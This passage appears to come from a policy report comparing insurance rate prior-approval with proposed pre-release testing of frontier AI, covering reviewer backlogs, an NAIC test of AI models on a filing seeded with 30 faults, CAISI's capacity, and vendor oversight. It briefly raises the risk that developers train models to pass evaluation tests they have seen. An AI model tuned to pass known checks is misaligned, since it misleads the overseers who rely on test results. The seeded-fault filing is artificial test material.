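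APCIA is probably right that small companies are more likely to file bad models, but the NAIC also has to consider how many people a mistake would affect. Suppose a model that prices 2 million policies has a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, and one that prices 20,000 policies has a 20 percent chance. The expected number of badly priced policies is 40,000 for the first and 4,000 for the second. It would be sensible to keep size as the main criterion and use complaints and grades to choose among companies of similar size.

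NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, thought a focus on large companies would be unfair and expected the monthly limits to delay filings. It also said its members usually find the NAIC's reviews slower than the states' own. If so, priority may burden large companies more than it helps them. NAMIC would prefer state departments to rebuild their own staffs, since the departments have the legal authority to decide. That would be better than a shared queue, but departments use the NAIC's team largely because they can't hire enough people.

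Insurers also dislike the secrecy around the service. The NAIC doesn't publish a list of the states that have signed up, and Allstate said such a list would let it direct a state to an existing report on the same model. Allstate also wanted to know when the team was reviewing one of its filings. Both changes would be easy to make and would reveal no trade secrets. NAMIC worried that some states protect confidential information less well than others. It praised Maine's agreement with the NAIC, mainly because the agreement relies on strong state laws, and asked the NAIC to specify each participating state's legal authority to share the material.

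### An experiment with AI reviewers

If AI could review filings well, much of the shortage might disappear. To test this, two members of the NAIC's team wrote a 40-page auto insurance filing, planted 30 faults in it and asked four AI models to find them. They presented the results in April 2026 in *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026).

They began by inventing a million insurance records in which twelve characteristics, such as the driver's age and past claims, affected the simulated costs. They then added 100 meaningless variables, each a random yes or no with 5 percent of answers set to yes, and deleted 30 percent of the answers so that the data would look incomplete. They kept the three meaningless variables with the lowest p-values and gave them names. According to the filing, these variables recorded whether a driver had recently bought a Fender guitar, a seminar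 from the Casualty Actuarial Society or tickets to see Coldplay.

According to the filing, guitar players have "good taste and avoid distasteful activities such as car accidents". It offered discounts for guitars and seminars and a surcharge for Coldplay tickets. The surcharge also applied to anyone whose ticket history was missing. About 3.5 percent of drivers had a recorded purchase, and more than eight times as many would pay the surcharge because the vendor had no data on them.

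Some of the other faults were more technical:

- The text said the insurer used 80 percent of its data to build the model, but a table showed 70 percent.
- The text named the wrong probability distribution and the wrong link function.
- The charts comparing predicted and actual costs used the data that had built the model.
- The filing didn't say how many variables the insurer had tried before choosing these.
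- The person certifying the model, Dug Waffles Kloese, was not an actuary but claimed to have worked closely with one. (Dug is apparently a dog.)

Perez and Kloese based their instructions to the AI models on the NAIC's checklist for GLMs. After the first round, they noted which faults the models had missed, added or rewrote questions, and tried again. The table shows how many of the 30 faults each model found.

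| AI model | First instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Opus 4.5) | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek (v3.2) | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini (through NotebookLM) | 5 | 10 |
| GPT (GPT-5, then GPT-5.2) | 2 | 14 |

The average score doubled, from 6.25 to 12.5, but the best models still missed more than half the faults. The improvement came mainly from questions about whether variables made sense and whether the documents were complete. More models noticed the absurd explanations and the unqualified certifier, but several still missed the conflicting percentages, the wrong distribution and the charts based on the wrong data.

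The second scores probably overstate how well the revised instructions would work on a new filing. Perez and Kloese rewrote their questions after seeing what the models had missed, then tested the new questions on the same faults. An insurer makes the same mistake when it tests a model on the data used to build it. A fair test would need a second filing with different faults. GPT's score may also have improved partly because the researchers used a newer version in the second round.

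DeepSeek scored two points lower when the questions were more specific. Its first-round answer criticized the insurer for fishing for low p-values, one of the filing's most serious faults, but its second-round answer didn't mention this. The drop could be chance, since AI models can give different answers to the same question. It could also mean that a detailed checklist makes a model miss problems that aren't on it. Human reviewers might have the same trouble, but the presentation gives no human score for comparison. The scores also don't count false alarms, which matter because a reviewer has to check every fault the AI reports.

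Perez and Kloese concluded that AI "probably shouldn't" review a GLM by itself but can help a human reviewer by summarizing filings that run to thousands of pages, extracting tables, writing code and finding references. Their team already uses Microsoft's Copilot for such work. Before and after the talk, they asked the audience whether people preparing a filing would let AI check it first. The share who would consider it or had already done it fell from 82 to 77 percent, and the share who saw no benefit rose from 4 to 19 percent.

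These AI models date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in December 2026. Perez and Kloese listed testing newer versions as possible future work. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), from August, mentions their presentation but no new test. A rerun would be easy because they designed the filing to be shared without revealing anyone's secrets. But if the filing and its list of faults have been online since April, newer models may have been trained on the answers, so a rerun should use new faults.

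### The people who test frontier models

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for the work the administration has given it. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

In November 2026 the Associated Press described CAISI as "tiny" and reported that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). In an office that small, the planned move of three senior officials to the White House could noticeably reduce how much testing it can do. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters relayed a report that the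 commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to a NIST figure cited in Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. If it did them all after its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. It has since taken on more work. Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI will conduct targeted research as well as test models before release. It also assesses some Chinese models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it assessed in April.

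If the five American developers with agreements each submitted a model every two months, CAISI would receive 2.5 models a month, and at its past pace it would fall further behind each month. It could probably work faster if it had to, since its past pace is not necessarily its limit. But an evaluation can be anything from a few automated tests to weeks of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so CAISI could also keep up by testing each model less thoroughly.

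A fixed review period makes that more likely. If each of those 2.5 models a month got a 30-day review, CAISI would have an average of 2.5 under review at once. But if the models arrived at random, it would have five or more about 11 percent of the time. Developers often release models soon after their competitors do, so busy periods would probably be more common than that. A team staffed for the average would sometimes have half the people it needed and still have only 30 days. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers more time with each model, but it wouldn't help a team that receives more work than it can finish.

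Unlike most insurance reviewers, CAISI's staff also run their own tests, and they may have to invent new ones as models improve. But they can reuse some tests on the next model, and there are far fewer frontier models each year than insurance filings.

Money and staff are of little use to testers who can't get the models, as reportedly happened to Britain's better-funded institute in September.

### What would shorten the wait

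Insurers already pay fees when they file, and higher fees could pay for more reviewers. Suppose a reviewer costs a department $200,000 a year and completes 40 reviews. A $5,000 fee would cover each review. That is five cents per car for the hypothetical insurer with 100,000 cars but $5 per car for a company with 1,000, so a fair fee would depend on the insurer's size.

Drug regulation offers a precedent. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs, in return for a commitment to faster reviews, and approval times fell. Critics worry that the agency now depends on money from the companies it regulates. A fee required by law would carry less of this risk than voluntary payments, because a company couldn't stop paying after a decision it disliked.

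CAISI could double its $15 million budget by charging each of the five developers an annual fee of $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Hiring would be harder, because candidates can usually earn much more at the companies whose models they would test. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

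Shared reports save the most work when many regulators review the same model. If a full review takes ten days, five states working separately spend 50 days. If one state writes a report and the other four each need two days to apply it to their own law, they spend 18. Halverson would go further and have regulators approve a vendor's model once, so that insurers could use it without justifying it again. Guidewire would benefit from this. A mistake in a shared report could spread to every state that relies on it. Regulators could limit that risk by having a second team check the most widely used reports.

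The United States and Britain have conducted at least one joint AI assessment in 2026, according to NIST. More joint assessments would help, especially if developers have to repeat similar tests for several governments. But two testers who use the same methods will miss the same dangers, so they should divide some of the work and duplicate the rest.

Triage can work quickly because waits fall steeply once a department has some slack. In the earlier example, moving 1.5 of the 9.5 monthly filings out of the queue cuts the average stay from two months to half a month. Flex bands do this for small rate changes. Allstate's filing software also helps by flagging cases in which the data show no need for a rate change, so an employee can decide whether to file at all.

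A clear rule can also settle a question for many reviews at once. Pennsylvania has drafted one for missing customer data. If a variable is missing for no more than 2.5 percent of customers, the insurer would not have to do anything further. Above that, it would have to ask customers for the information. According to the NAIC task force's minutes from August 2025, a Florida regulator considered asking every consumer unworkable. In November a Missouri regulator doubted that the states could agree on a common answer, but a state that adopts its own rule can still avoid arguing the point in every filing.

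Triage is riskier for frontier AI than for insurance filings. There are few models, so skipping some saves less work, and a mistake about one could do much more harm than a bad auto rate. Spending less time on small updates to a model that testers already know makes more sense than skipping a new model because its developer is small.

AI can speed up reviewers, but it also lets companies file more often, as earlier technology did. Suppose AI doubles the example department's capacity from 10 reviews a month to 20. If filings also double, from 9.5 a month to 19, the average time a filing spends in the department falls from two months to one. If filings rise to 20 a month, the backlog grows without limit. A department that buys AI tools should therefore track how many more filings it receives.

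The best early use of AI may be to check filings before companies submit them. The NAIC plans to add software to SERFF that compares filings with a state's checklists and laws and advises a human reviewer. Once a check works well, the state can let insurers run it before they file. This would catch missing documents and contradictions without a round of objections. The queue example suggests that even one fewer round could save months.

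Insurers would also learn to write filings that pass the software, so a reviewer would still have to look for faults the software doesn't check for. Similarly, CAISI could save time by giving frontier AI developers some of its tests to run before they submit a model, but it would have to keep others secret, because developers could train a model to do well on any test they had seen.

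## What does prior approval do to price, supply and new methods?

A long wait for approval matters most if it changes what customers pay or what they can buy. Consumer groups say prior approval has saved drivers billions of dollars, while insurers say it drives companies away and holds back better pricing. States have used different systems long enough for economists to compare them, but the comparisons are less clear-cut than either side suggests.

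### Auto insurance prices

Average premiums are a poor measure of what regulation does, because claims cost more in some states than in others. Economists often instead use the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. The hypothetical insurer that expects $780 in claims on a $1,200 premium has a loss ratio of 0.65. If a regulator held the premium to $1,100, the ratio would rise to 0.71.

The economist Scott Harrington compared states over 25 years and summarized the results in the Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* (2002). Loss ratios were slightly higher in prior-approval states, so drivers there got more back in claims per dollar of premium. But the difference was negligible, barely reached statistical significance and came mostly from the 1970s. Harrington found stronger evidence of two drawbacks. Prior-approval states had more drivers in residual markets, the last-resort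 pools for people no insurer accepts voluntarily, even when he excluded the states with the largest pools. Their loss ratios and insurance spending also varied more from year to year.

*Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets* (Tennyson, 2007) suggests a reason for the swings. If insurers need approval for every price change and can't be sure the next one will be approved, they change prices less often and by larger amounts. When costs grow 5 percent a year, an insurer that files annually asks for 5 percent each time, but one that files every third year asks for 15.8 percent.

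Regulation has not always lowered prices. *Rate Regulation and the Industrial Organization of Automobile Insurance* (Suponcic and Tennyson, 1998) reviews studies of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which tended to find that regulation raised premiums relative to claims, apparently by discouraging competition. Later studies found that it lowered premiums by 3 to 7 cents per dollar of claims, or $23 to $55 a year for a car with $780 in expected claims.

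Their own figures for 1989 leave out California, where Proposition 103 had just passed. Most of the regulated states used prior approval.

| Average state in 1989 | Rates not actively regulated (24 states) | Rates regulated (25 states) | Five strictest regulated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium per dollar of claims | $1.39 | $1.34 | $1.23 |
| Insurers selling auto coverage | 108 | 97 | 83 |
| Combined market share of State Farm, Allstate, Farmers and Nationwide | 44% | 39% | 28% |

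A lower premium per dollar of claims doesn't help drivers if claims become more expensive, and an increase of less than 4 percent would cancel the difference between $1.39 and $1.34. *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs* (Weiss, Tennyson and Regan, 2010) found higher claim costs and more frequent claims in states where regulators held premiums down between 1980 and 1998.

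Massachusetts shows how this might happen. The state's pricing rules made some drivers pay less than their expected cost and others pay more. Derrig and Tennyson (2011) found that from 1993 to 2004, claim costs grew faster in towns where the average driver received a subsidy, and fastest where the subsidy was largest. Subsidized drivers have less financial reason to drive carefully or drive less. They may also buy more coverage, as Su and Tennyson (2023) found among Massachusetts drivers whose regulated prices understated their risk.

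### Where regulators held prices down hardest

After adjusting for market size, income and other differences between states, Suponcic and Tennyson estimated that regulated states had 3.5 percent fewer auto insurers from 1987 to 1992, and that the five strictest states had 27 percent fewer. So ordinary rate regulation seems to have had little effect on the number of insurers, while strict price control had a large one. But they defined a strict state as one where at least 20 percent of drivers were in the residual market throughout the 1980s, so they were partly selecting states whose insurance markets already had problems.

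The Massachusetts insurance commissioner set auto rates, which goes well beyond prior approval. About half of the state's drivers were in the residual market during the 1980s, and 72 percent were in 1989, according to Robert Litan's testimony to Congress, published as Brookings' *Deregulating Auto Insurance* (2001). Some high-risk drivers received subsidies of up to 60 percent, while some lower-risk drivers paid 11 percent more than they would have in a competitive market. The state's ten largest auto insurers were all national companies in 1982, but only three were by 1998.

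South Carolina's residual market pool covered 42 percent of the state's drivers in 1992 and had run up a deficit of $2.4 billion by 1999. That year the state substantially deregulated rates and began phasing out subsidies. The number of insurers then roughly doubled from an average of 59, and the pool shrank from a peak of about a million drivers to about 50,000. New Jersey loosened its rules in 2003, after more than 20 auto insurers had left in ten years. Tennyson reports that the number of companies then rose from 17 to 39.

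These are large changes, and the insurers' return is good evidence that the old rules had kept them out. The reforms are weaker evidence about price. Overall premiums fell in South Carolina after deregulation, but Litan notes that claim costs fell too.

### States regulate when prices are rising

The timing of changes to rating laws is rarely random. Massachusetts tried competitive auto rates for one year, then returned to regulation in 1979 with mandatory rebates. California voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, during a surge in claim costs, and several other states restored prior approval around the same time. Illinois adopted its new rating laws in 2026 after State Farm's 27.2 percent increase.

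Suppose claim costs usually grow 3 percent a year, jump 15 percent in one year and then return to 3 percent growth. If the legislature adopts prior approval after the jump, premium growth will slow whether or not the law works. Deregulation comes when claim costs are already growing slowly. Harrington notes that slower growth in the 1990s let states deregulate without large rate increases, and sometimes with reductions. Supporters of either reform can therefore point to better prices afterward.

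Comparing states in the same year can also mislead, because states with expensive insurance may be more likely to regulate it. Weiss and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for this, which makes their results more convincing than a simple comparison. When Tennyson surveyed 161 insurance scholars and other experts in 2013, most said that prior approval left auto insurance customers no better off, according to Insurance Journal. That fairly summarizes the academic evidence, but most of the evidence concerns average prices, so it is less useful for judging whether review protects particular customers from a plan like Allstate's.

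### What Proposition 103 achieved

The Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurance Regulation What Works* (2019) estimates that California drivers saved $154 billion over the first 30 years of Proposition 103, or about $5 billion a year, and advocates credit the law for the savings. In Insurance Journal's *Consumer Federation Says Prior Approval Works, Industry Says Not True* (2008), the federation's insurance director, J. Robert Hunter, argued that consumers "fare best" under prior approval and that competition did not suffer.

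Any such estimate depends on what Californians would have paid without the law. Suppose a driver pays $800 but would have paid $1,100 if premiums had grown as fast as in the rest of the country. The apparent saving is $300. If better road safety in California would have kept the premium to $950 anyway, the law saved this driver only $150.

Claim costs in California fell sharply after 1988. Litan reports that the economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell mainly credited the end of a type of lawsuit against insurers and stricter enforcement of seat belt and drunk driving laws. They gave Proposition 103 some credit because its 20 percent discount for good drivers rewarded safe driving. Court rulings prevented the state from fully carrying out the law's 20 percent rate cut. Some of the $154 billion may be savings from rate review, but the law did not produce all of it.

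Home insurance has fared much worse. State Farm's California company stopped accepting new home insurance applications in May 2023 and said in 2024 that it would drop about 72,000 property policies. The FAIR Plan, California's last-resort property insurer, grew from about 200,000 policies in 2020 to more than 600,000 by mid-2025. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it had to collect $1 billion from private insurers, which could pass part of the cost on to their customers.

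Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, blames the underlying losses. He argues in *The Uninsurable Future* (2025) that climate change is making disasters worse and that neither deregulation in Florida nor large rate increases in California address this. Insurers place more of the blame on rates that lag behind costs. If the hypothetical insurer's claims grow 5 percent while it waits a year for approval, it needs an average premium of about $1,256 by the time it can charge $1,200.

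California's auto and home insurance markets operate under the same prior-approval law but have had different results. Auto claim costs fell after 1988, and Jaffee and Russell found that insurers did not leave and the residual market did not grow. In home insurance, wildfire losses later rose quickly, insurers could not base rates on wildfire models until 2025, and the market shrank. Litan wrote in 2001 that California had avoided trouble because costs fell, and warned that regulation would hold rates too low if costs rose. The home insurance shortage fits that warning, although wildfires would have made coverage expensive under any law.

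Many states exposed to hail and thunderstorms let insurers raise rates faster as losses grow, according to *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, a presentation that Mike Goldman of the actuarial consultancy Perr & Knight gave to an NAIC task force in May 2026. More insurers stay in these states, but homeowners pay more, accept higher deductibles or get less money for an old roof.

### Do strict states raise prices elsewhere?

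An insurer that can't raise rates enough in one state might try to make up the money in another. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, looked for this in home insurance filings from 2009 to 2019. They measured a state's strictness by how far its insurers fell short of the rate changes their own calculations called for:

strictness = 1 − average of (rate change received / rate change indicated)

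If the hypothetical insurer's data indicate a 6.7 percent increase and it receives 3.9 percent, the ratio is 0.58 and the filing contributes 0.42 to the state's score. The median ratio across the filings in the study was 0.5. The study then sorted states into three equal groups, from strictest to loosest.

This measure usefully reflects what regulators do, since two states with the same kind of rating law can treat insurers very differently. But it also counts a regulator's valid objection as strictness. The hypothetical insurer, for example, received only 3.9 percent because its forecast of claim growth was too high. Oh and colleagues respond that insurers earned lower profits in the strict states, which suggests that regulators there did more than correct inflated requests.

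One study found that when an insurer had large losses in other states, it raised rates in the loosest states by an extra 0.94 percentage points a year, compared with a usual increase of 3.3 percent. It did not do so in the strictest states. Losses in states of high or medium strictness drove these increases, while losses in other loose states had no clear effect. This difference is the best evidence that regulation matters, because if insurers were only learning that storms had become more dangerous, they should have learned it from losses in loose states too.

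As a second test, *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* compares price quotes for the same standard policy in 514 ZIP codes along the borders between strict and loose states, where homes on both sides face similar weather. After a disaster in a distant strict state, insurers with a substantial share of their business there raised prices 3 to 6 percent more on the loose side. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* adds a test based on states' rating rules and finds that strict regulation increases insurers' exits.

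State regulators dispute the conclusion. In a June 2026 draft, *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation*, the NAIC's Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force says insurers must justify each state's rates with that state's expected costs. The task force accepts that a disaster can raise prices elsewhere by making lumber, labor and reinsurance (insurance for insurers) more expensive, but it doesn't consider this a subsidy. By its definition, a subsidy is structural only if it affects the whole market and rates are too low in one state and too high in another.

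The draft also objects to using the gap between indicated and received rates as evidence. An indicated rate is one estimate within a reasonable range, and insurers often ask for less to stay competitive. *Homeowners Insurance* (Niami, 2026), a presentation for the trade group APCIA, reports that the gap is larger in use-and-file states, where rates don't need prior approval. That is a serious challenge to any measure that attributes the gap to regulators.

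Niami's other argument is weaker. In 2025, insurers' claims and expenses ranged from 40 percent of premiums in one state to 203 percent in another, and Niami thinks the range would be narrower if insurers were cross-subsidizing. But a subsidy would make some states less profitable and others more profitable, which would widen the range. Niami also cites a New York law that forbids insurers to recover losses from a general rate cut ordered by another state, but the legislators who passed it evidently thought insurers might try to do so.

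The task force's own evidence comes from small reviews that the NAIC's research center made of insurers' filings. The center compared Iowa filings before and after a 2017 hailstorm in Minnesota, and Virginia filings before and after two hurricanes and the 2018 California wildfires. None of the filings included losses from other states, and the center saw no changes in method that would shift costs. After the hailstorm, one insurer in Iowa raised its profit allowance from 6 to 7 percent, but others lowered theirs, in one case from 7 to 5 percent.

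The wildfire comparison comes closest to testing the economists' claim, because the economists cite California as a strict state and Virginia as a loose one. But the comparison covered only eight filings before the fires and eight after. If rate changes typically vary by 4 percentage points from filing to filing, detecting an average effect of 0.94 points would take about 145 filings in each period. The reviews can rule out that an insurer openly charged Virginians for California's fires, but they can't rule out a modest change in the share of an indicated increase that insurers request.

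Part of the dispute is about definitions. Suppose any premium from $1,150 to $1,250 is reasonable in a loose state, and an insurer raises its premium there from $1,160 to $1,240 after losing money in a strict state. Oh and colleagues would count the increase as a spillover, but it is not a subsidy under the task force's definition, because both prices are justified. The economists would need reliable estimates of expected losses to show a subsidy in the task force's sense, and they admit that these are hard to get. To refute the economists, the NAIC would need to show, with a large sample, that insurers hit by losses in strict states raised prices in loose states no more than other insurers did.

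The evidence for spillovers is currently stronger than the evidence against them, but their cost seems modest. Oh and colleagues estimate that spillovers would add $2.4 billion to premiums in the loosest states over ten years, compared with the about $120 billion Americans pay for home insurance each year. The task force was still discussing comments on its draft in August, according to NAMIC (2026).

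### New methods and company size

There is little direct evidence that prior approval slows the adoption of new modeling methods. Maggie Kong, who managed predictive modeling at Allstate, told Actuarial Review that questions designed for older methods could give insurers a reason "to stay in the past". In PropertyCasualty360, Halverson says waiting for approval has delayed products such as flood policies that pay automatically when a sensor records a certain water level, but he gives no figures. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people whose companies would benefit from faster approval.

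California's former ban on wildfire models kept an important method out of its rates, but a ban is different from a slow review. Even under those rules, six California insurers priced wildfire risk in different ways. Judson Boomhower and colleagues found this by reconstructing the insurers' pricing formulas from public filings and data on 100,000 homes, according to UC San Diego.

Researchers could test the question more directly with the dates in SERFF. They could compare how long the same model took to reach customers under different systems, and count the models that insurers never filed in the strictest states.

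The evidence on company size is better. The four big auto insurers had smaller market shares in regulated states and much smaller ones in the strictest, which contradicts the usual prediction that approval favors large companies. Suponcic and Tennyson explain that a limit on profit costs the most efficient companies most, because they could earn more elsewhere. A national company can also easily move its capital to another state. Tennyson adds that small insurers operating in one state may have an advantage in negotiations, because a regulator who sets their rates too low could bankrupt them.

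This doesn't answer the complaint that the fixed costs of AI approval would favor large developers. Big insurers lost ground because regulators limited their profits, and none of the AI proposals described so far would limit developers' profits.

### What could happen again with AI

Several of insurance's worst problems come from holding prices below cost. Residual markets grow because insurers don't want customers who lose them money. Subsidies weaken drivers' reasons to be careful, and companies leave when they expect losses. A developer whose AI model won approval could charge whatever customers would pay, so there is little reason to expect an AI approval law to cause these problems. Massachusetts's experience in the 1980s is therefore weak evidence against such a law.

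Prior approval can delay a product even when the regulator doesn't control its price. While waiting for approval, an insurer can keep collecting its old premium and a developer can keep selling its old model, but AI models go out of date much faster than rating plans. If a new model would lead the market for six months, a 60-day review that starts when the model is ready uses up a third of that time. The loss is smaller if competitors face the same wait or if testers can start before the developer finishes.

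A developer may also release its model in other countries first. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but delayed its European Union launch until July after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. The case shows that a company will launch elsewhere while a regulator asks questions, although it involved a privacy dispute and not an approval system. An insurer can't cover a house in Los Angeles by selling a policy in Nevada, but someone abroad can use an AI model to attack an American computer network. An approval rule limited to American releases could therefore delay the benefits for Americans without removing the danger to them.

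Companies can also move their activity outside the reviewer's authority. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes home insurers shifting from the closely regulated market to surplus lines, a market for unusual risks in which states generally don't approve rates. An AI developer's closest equivalent is to keep a model for internal use, such as writing code and building its successor. If a law requires approval only for public release, a slow review could encourage developers to keep their most capable models in-house. This is one reason to cover internal use, as Amodei proposes.

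When each filing is expensive, insurers file less often and ask for more each time. Developers might also do this, saving up several improvements and submitting them as one much more capable model. Reviewers would have fewer submissions to read, but each model would differ more from the last one they had tested, so their earlier work would help them less.

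## Does an approval still hold after the model changes or spreads?

A regulator approves one version of a model, and the company often has a newer one within a year or two. Other companies may also start using the model, for customers and purposes the regulator never considered. When a model changes, insurance departments mainly respond by requiring a new filing. They have made less progress on models that spread to other companies, because many of the models insurers use come from vendors that no insurance regulator supervises.

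### When an insurer refreshes its model

Where a state requires filing, an insurer may charge only the rates it has filed. Whether a change to a model needs a filing therefore depends on how the insurer uses the model. Many insurers run a GLM in-house and copy the resulting factors into the rate manual. They can re-estimate that model every week without notifying the regulator, because premiums are based on the filed factors until the insurer files new ones. But if a model scores each customer at the time of sale, a new formula can change premiums without changing any factor in the manual, so a state that reviews such a model needs to see the new version.

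In a typical refresh, the insurer keeps the model's structure and re-estimates its coefficients from newer claims. It then files the new factors, the data behind them and the effect on customers' bills. The NAIC's 2020 white paper adds questions for an insurer replacing a model, such as why the new one is better and which variables the insurer dropped.

A double lift chart is one way to compare the old and new models directly. The insurer sorts the cars in its holdout data by how much the new prediction differs from the old one, then checks both predictions against actual costs. The table shows invented results for three groups of equal size.

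| Group of cars | Old model predicted | New model predicted | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction is much lower | $800 | $680 | $700 |
| Predictions are about the same | $780 | $780 | $775 |
| New prediction is much higher | $760 | $880 | $850 |

Both models predict an average of $780, and the actual average is $775. Where their predictions differ, the new model's are much closer to the actual figures, which is a good reason to accept it.

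A reviewer also has to look at the changes in combination. If a refresh raises each of twelve factors by 3 percent and leaves the base rate alone, no single increase would look alarming, but a driver to whom all twelve apply will pay about 1.43 times the old premium (1.03^12).

An earlier approval shortens this review because the reviewer can focus on what changed. If the department has already accepted that short commutes reduce risk, a change in the factor from 0.80 to 0.79 leaves little to discuss. The old correspondence shows which objections the company has answered, and the NAIC's shared database may hold a report on the model.

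But the earlier approval doesn't guarantee the next one. The legal standard applies to the rates customers will pay now, and a model can become inaccurate without changing, as many did when people drove less during the pandemic. The law may also have changed. Even without a new filing, a commissioner can usually disapprove a rate already in use. In Florida, acceptances of hurricane models expire, so a vendor has to return for review even if it hasn't changed the model.

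A rating factor approved for one insurer may not suit another either. Suppose drivers with a low score from a vendor cost 30 percent more to insure, and one company files a factor of 1.30 for them. A second company already charges for accidents and traffic violations, which explain most of that difference, so a low score should add only 10 percent to its premiums. If it copies the 1.30, its low-scoring customers will pay 18 percent too much.

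### One vendor in many filings

In February 2026, a representative of the vendor Verisk told state regulators that probably hundreds of vendors, and potentially thousands, supply data and models to insurers (minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*, 2026). Insurance regulators have not overseen most of these vendors, because state insurance law mainly covers insurers. However, states license some organizations that pool insurers' claims data, and a few states let unlicensed vendors file models through SERFF. Otherwise, a state insurance department that wants to know how a vendor's score works has to ask an insurer, which may not know.

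A vendor's mistake can also spread without anyone seeing its full extent. Suppose 30 insurers, each with 200,000 customers, use the same vendor's score, and an update wrongly lowers it for 2 percent of drivers. The mistake affects 120,000 people, but each insurer sees only 4,000 of them. According to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described this problem to regulators in August. A vendor's update can change how an insurer's system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing.

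Accurate data can cause problems too. Stolyarov, the Nevada actuary, described a vendor that supplied records of traffic violations from several states' motor vehicle departments. Other states treat some commercial violations differently from Nevada, and insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law.

### The NAIC's vendor framework

In December 2025 the NAIC released a draft framework for these vendors, written by regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont. A vendor would have to register before insurers could use its data or models in work that directly affects consumers, such as pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure) and claims. It would describe how it develops, tests and updates its products and agree to give regulators documentation and test results on request. A state could also ask for a particular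 model to be filed, then approve it, with or without conditions, or disapprove it.

The drafters chose registration over licensing to limit the burden. Jason Lapham, the Colorado regulator who chairs the group, said a full license would involve extensive reporting and periodic examinations, according to NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). Registration would let regulators get the information they needed without licensing each vendor in every state.

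Although the draft called the process "registration," a vendor would in practice have needed permission to sell. It could not have become fully registered until a regulator approved its governance program, and insurers could not have used its products until it registered.

The NAIC received 23 comment letters, many of which opposed mandatory registration. The life insurers' association ACLI called the approach "unsupported by statutory authority". APCIA warned that vendors that don't focus exclusively on American insurers might be unwilling or unable to comply, which would leave insurers without those vendors' tools. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer group, replied that a light registration process resembles the form a vendor fills out for any new client.

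Ellsworth is right about the form, but the draft also required access to models and an annual attestation for each state. A company that sells general-purpose software might well decline to provide them. The draft's broad definitions might have covered a frontier AI developer whose model an insurer used to handle claims.

In March the group agreed to begin with pricing and underwriting only. Lapham said the process was "better described as a registry", according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The revised draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), followed in July.

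| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Data and models for pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of medical treatment | Data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance |
| Must the vendor register? | Yes, before insurers use the product | No, but the NAIC encourages it |
| Governance | A regulator approves it | The vendor describes it and attests to it every year |
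| Regulators' access | On request | On request, within set times |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may disallow the model | The state may stop insurers from using the product |
| After a material change | The vendor notifies regulators | The vendor reports it to the registry |

The July draft leaves each state's filing requirements unchanged. An insurer can include the vendor's model in its own filing, or the vendor can file it separately, whichever the regulator requests. Either way, the insurer must check that the model suits its customers. The registry would also show regulators which insurers have bought which products, so a state that found a flaw could quickly identify the affected companies.

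Commenters raised five main concerns in eleven letters on this version, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Some asked whether registration would really be voluntary if regulators could restrict a vendor's products. Others worried about confidentiality or thought the framework duplicated existing reviews.

Vendors would also have to certify that their products comply with the law in every state where insurers use them. They objected that they can't control this, which is reasonable, because an insurer can use an accurate score unlawfully. A fairer rule would have vendors certify their own data and tests and state which uses they have tested.

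The fifth concern was that the draft requires vendors to report material changes but doesn't define them objectively, so vendors would decide which updates regulators hear about. A workable definition might be any update that moves at least 1 percent of customers into a different price group. The vendor could calculate this by running the old and new versions on the same records.

A drafting group planned to revise the framework for possible adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC's web page *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) lists a one-hour session on November 16 but no vote, so the framework is best treated as a proposal. Adoption alone would not bind any vendor, since the NAIC can't make state law. According to the July draft, some states may need new statutes just to keep vendors' information confidential.

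### Checks while the model is in use

A filing tells a regulator little about AI that an insurer uses outside its rates, for example to sort claims or answer customers. The NAIC has therefore been developing a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about the AI they already use. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), an early draft, has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts the AI models in each area of the business, including how many directly affect consumers and how many the insurer introduced in the past year.
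- Exhibit B asks how the company governs its AI, including how it tests systems from vendors.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks what data the models use.

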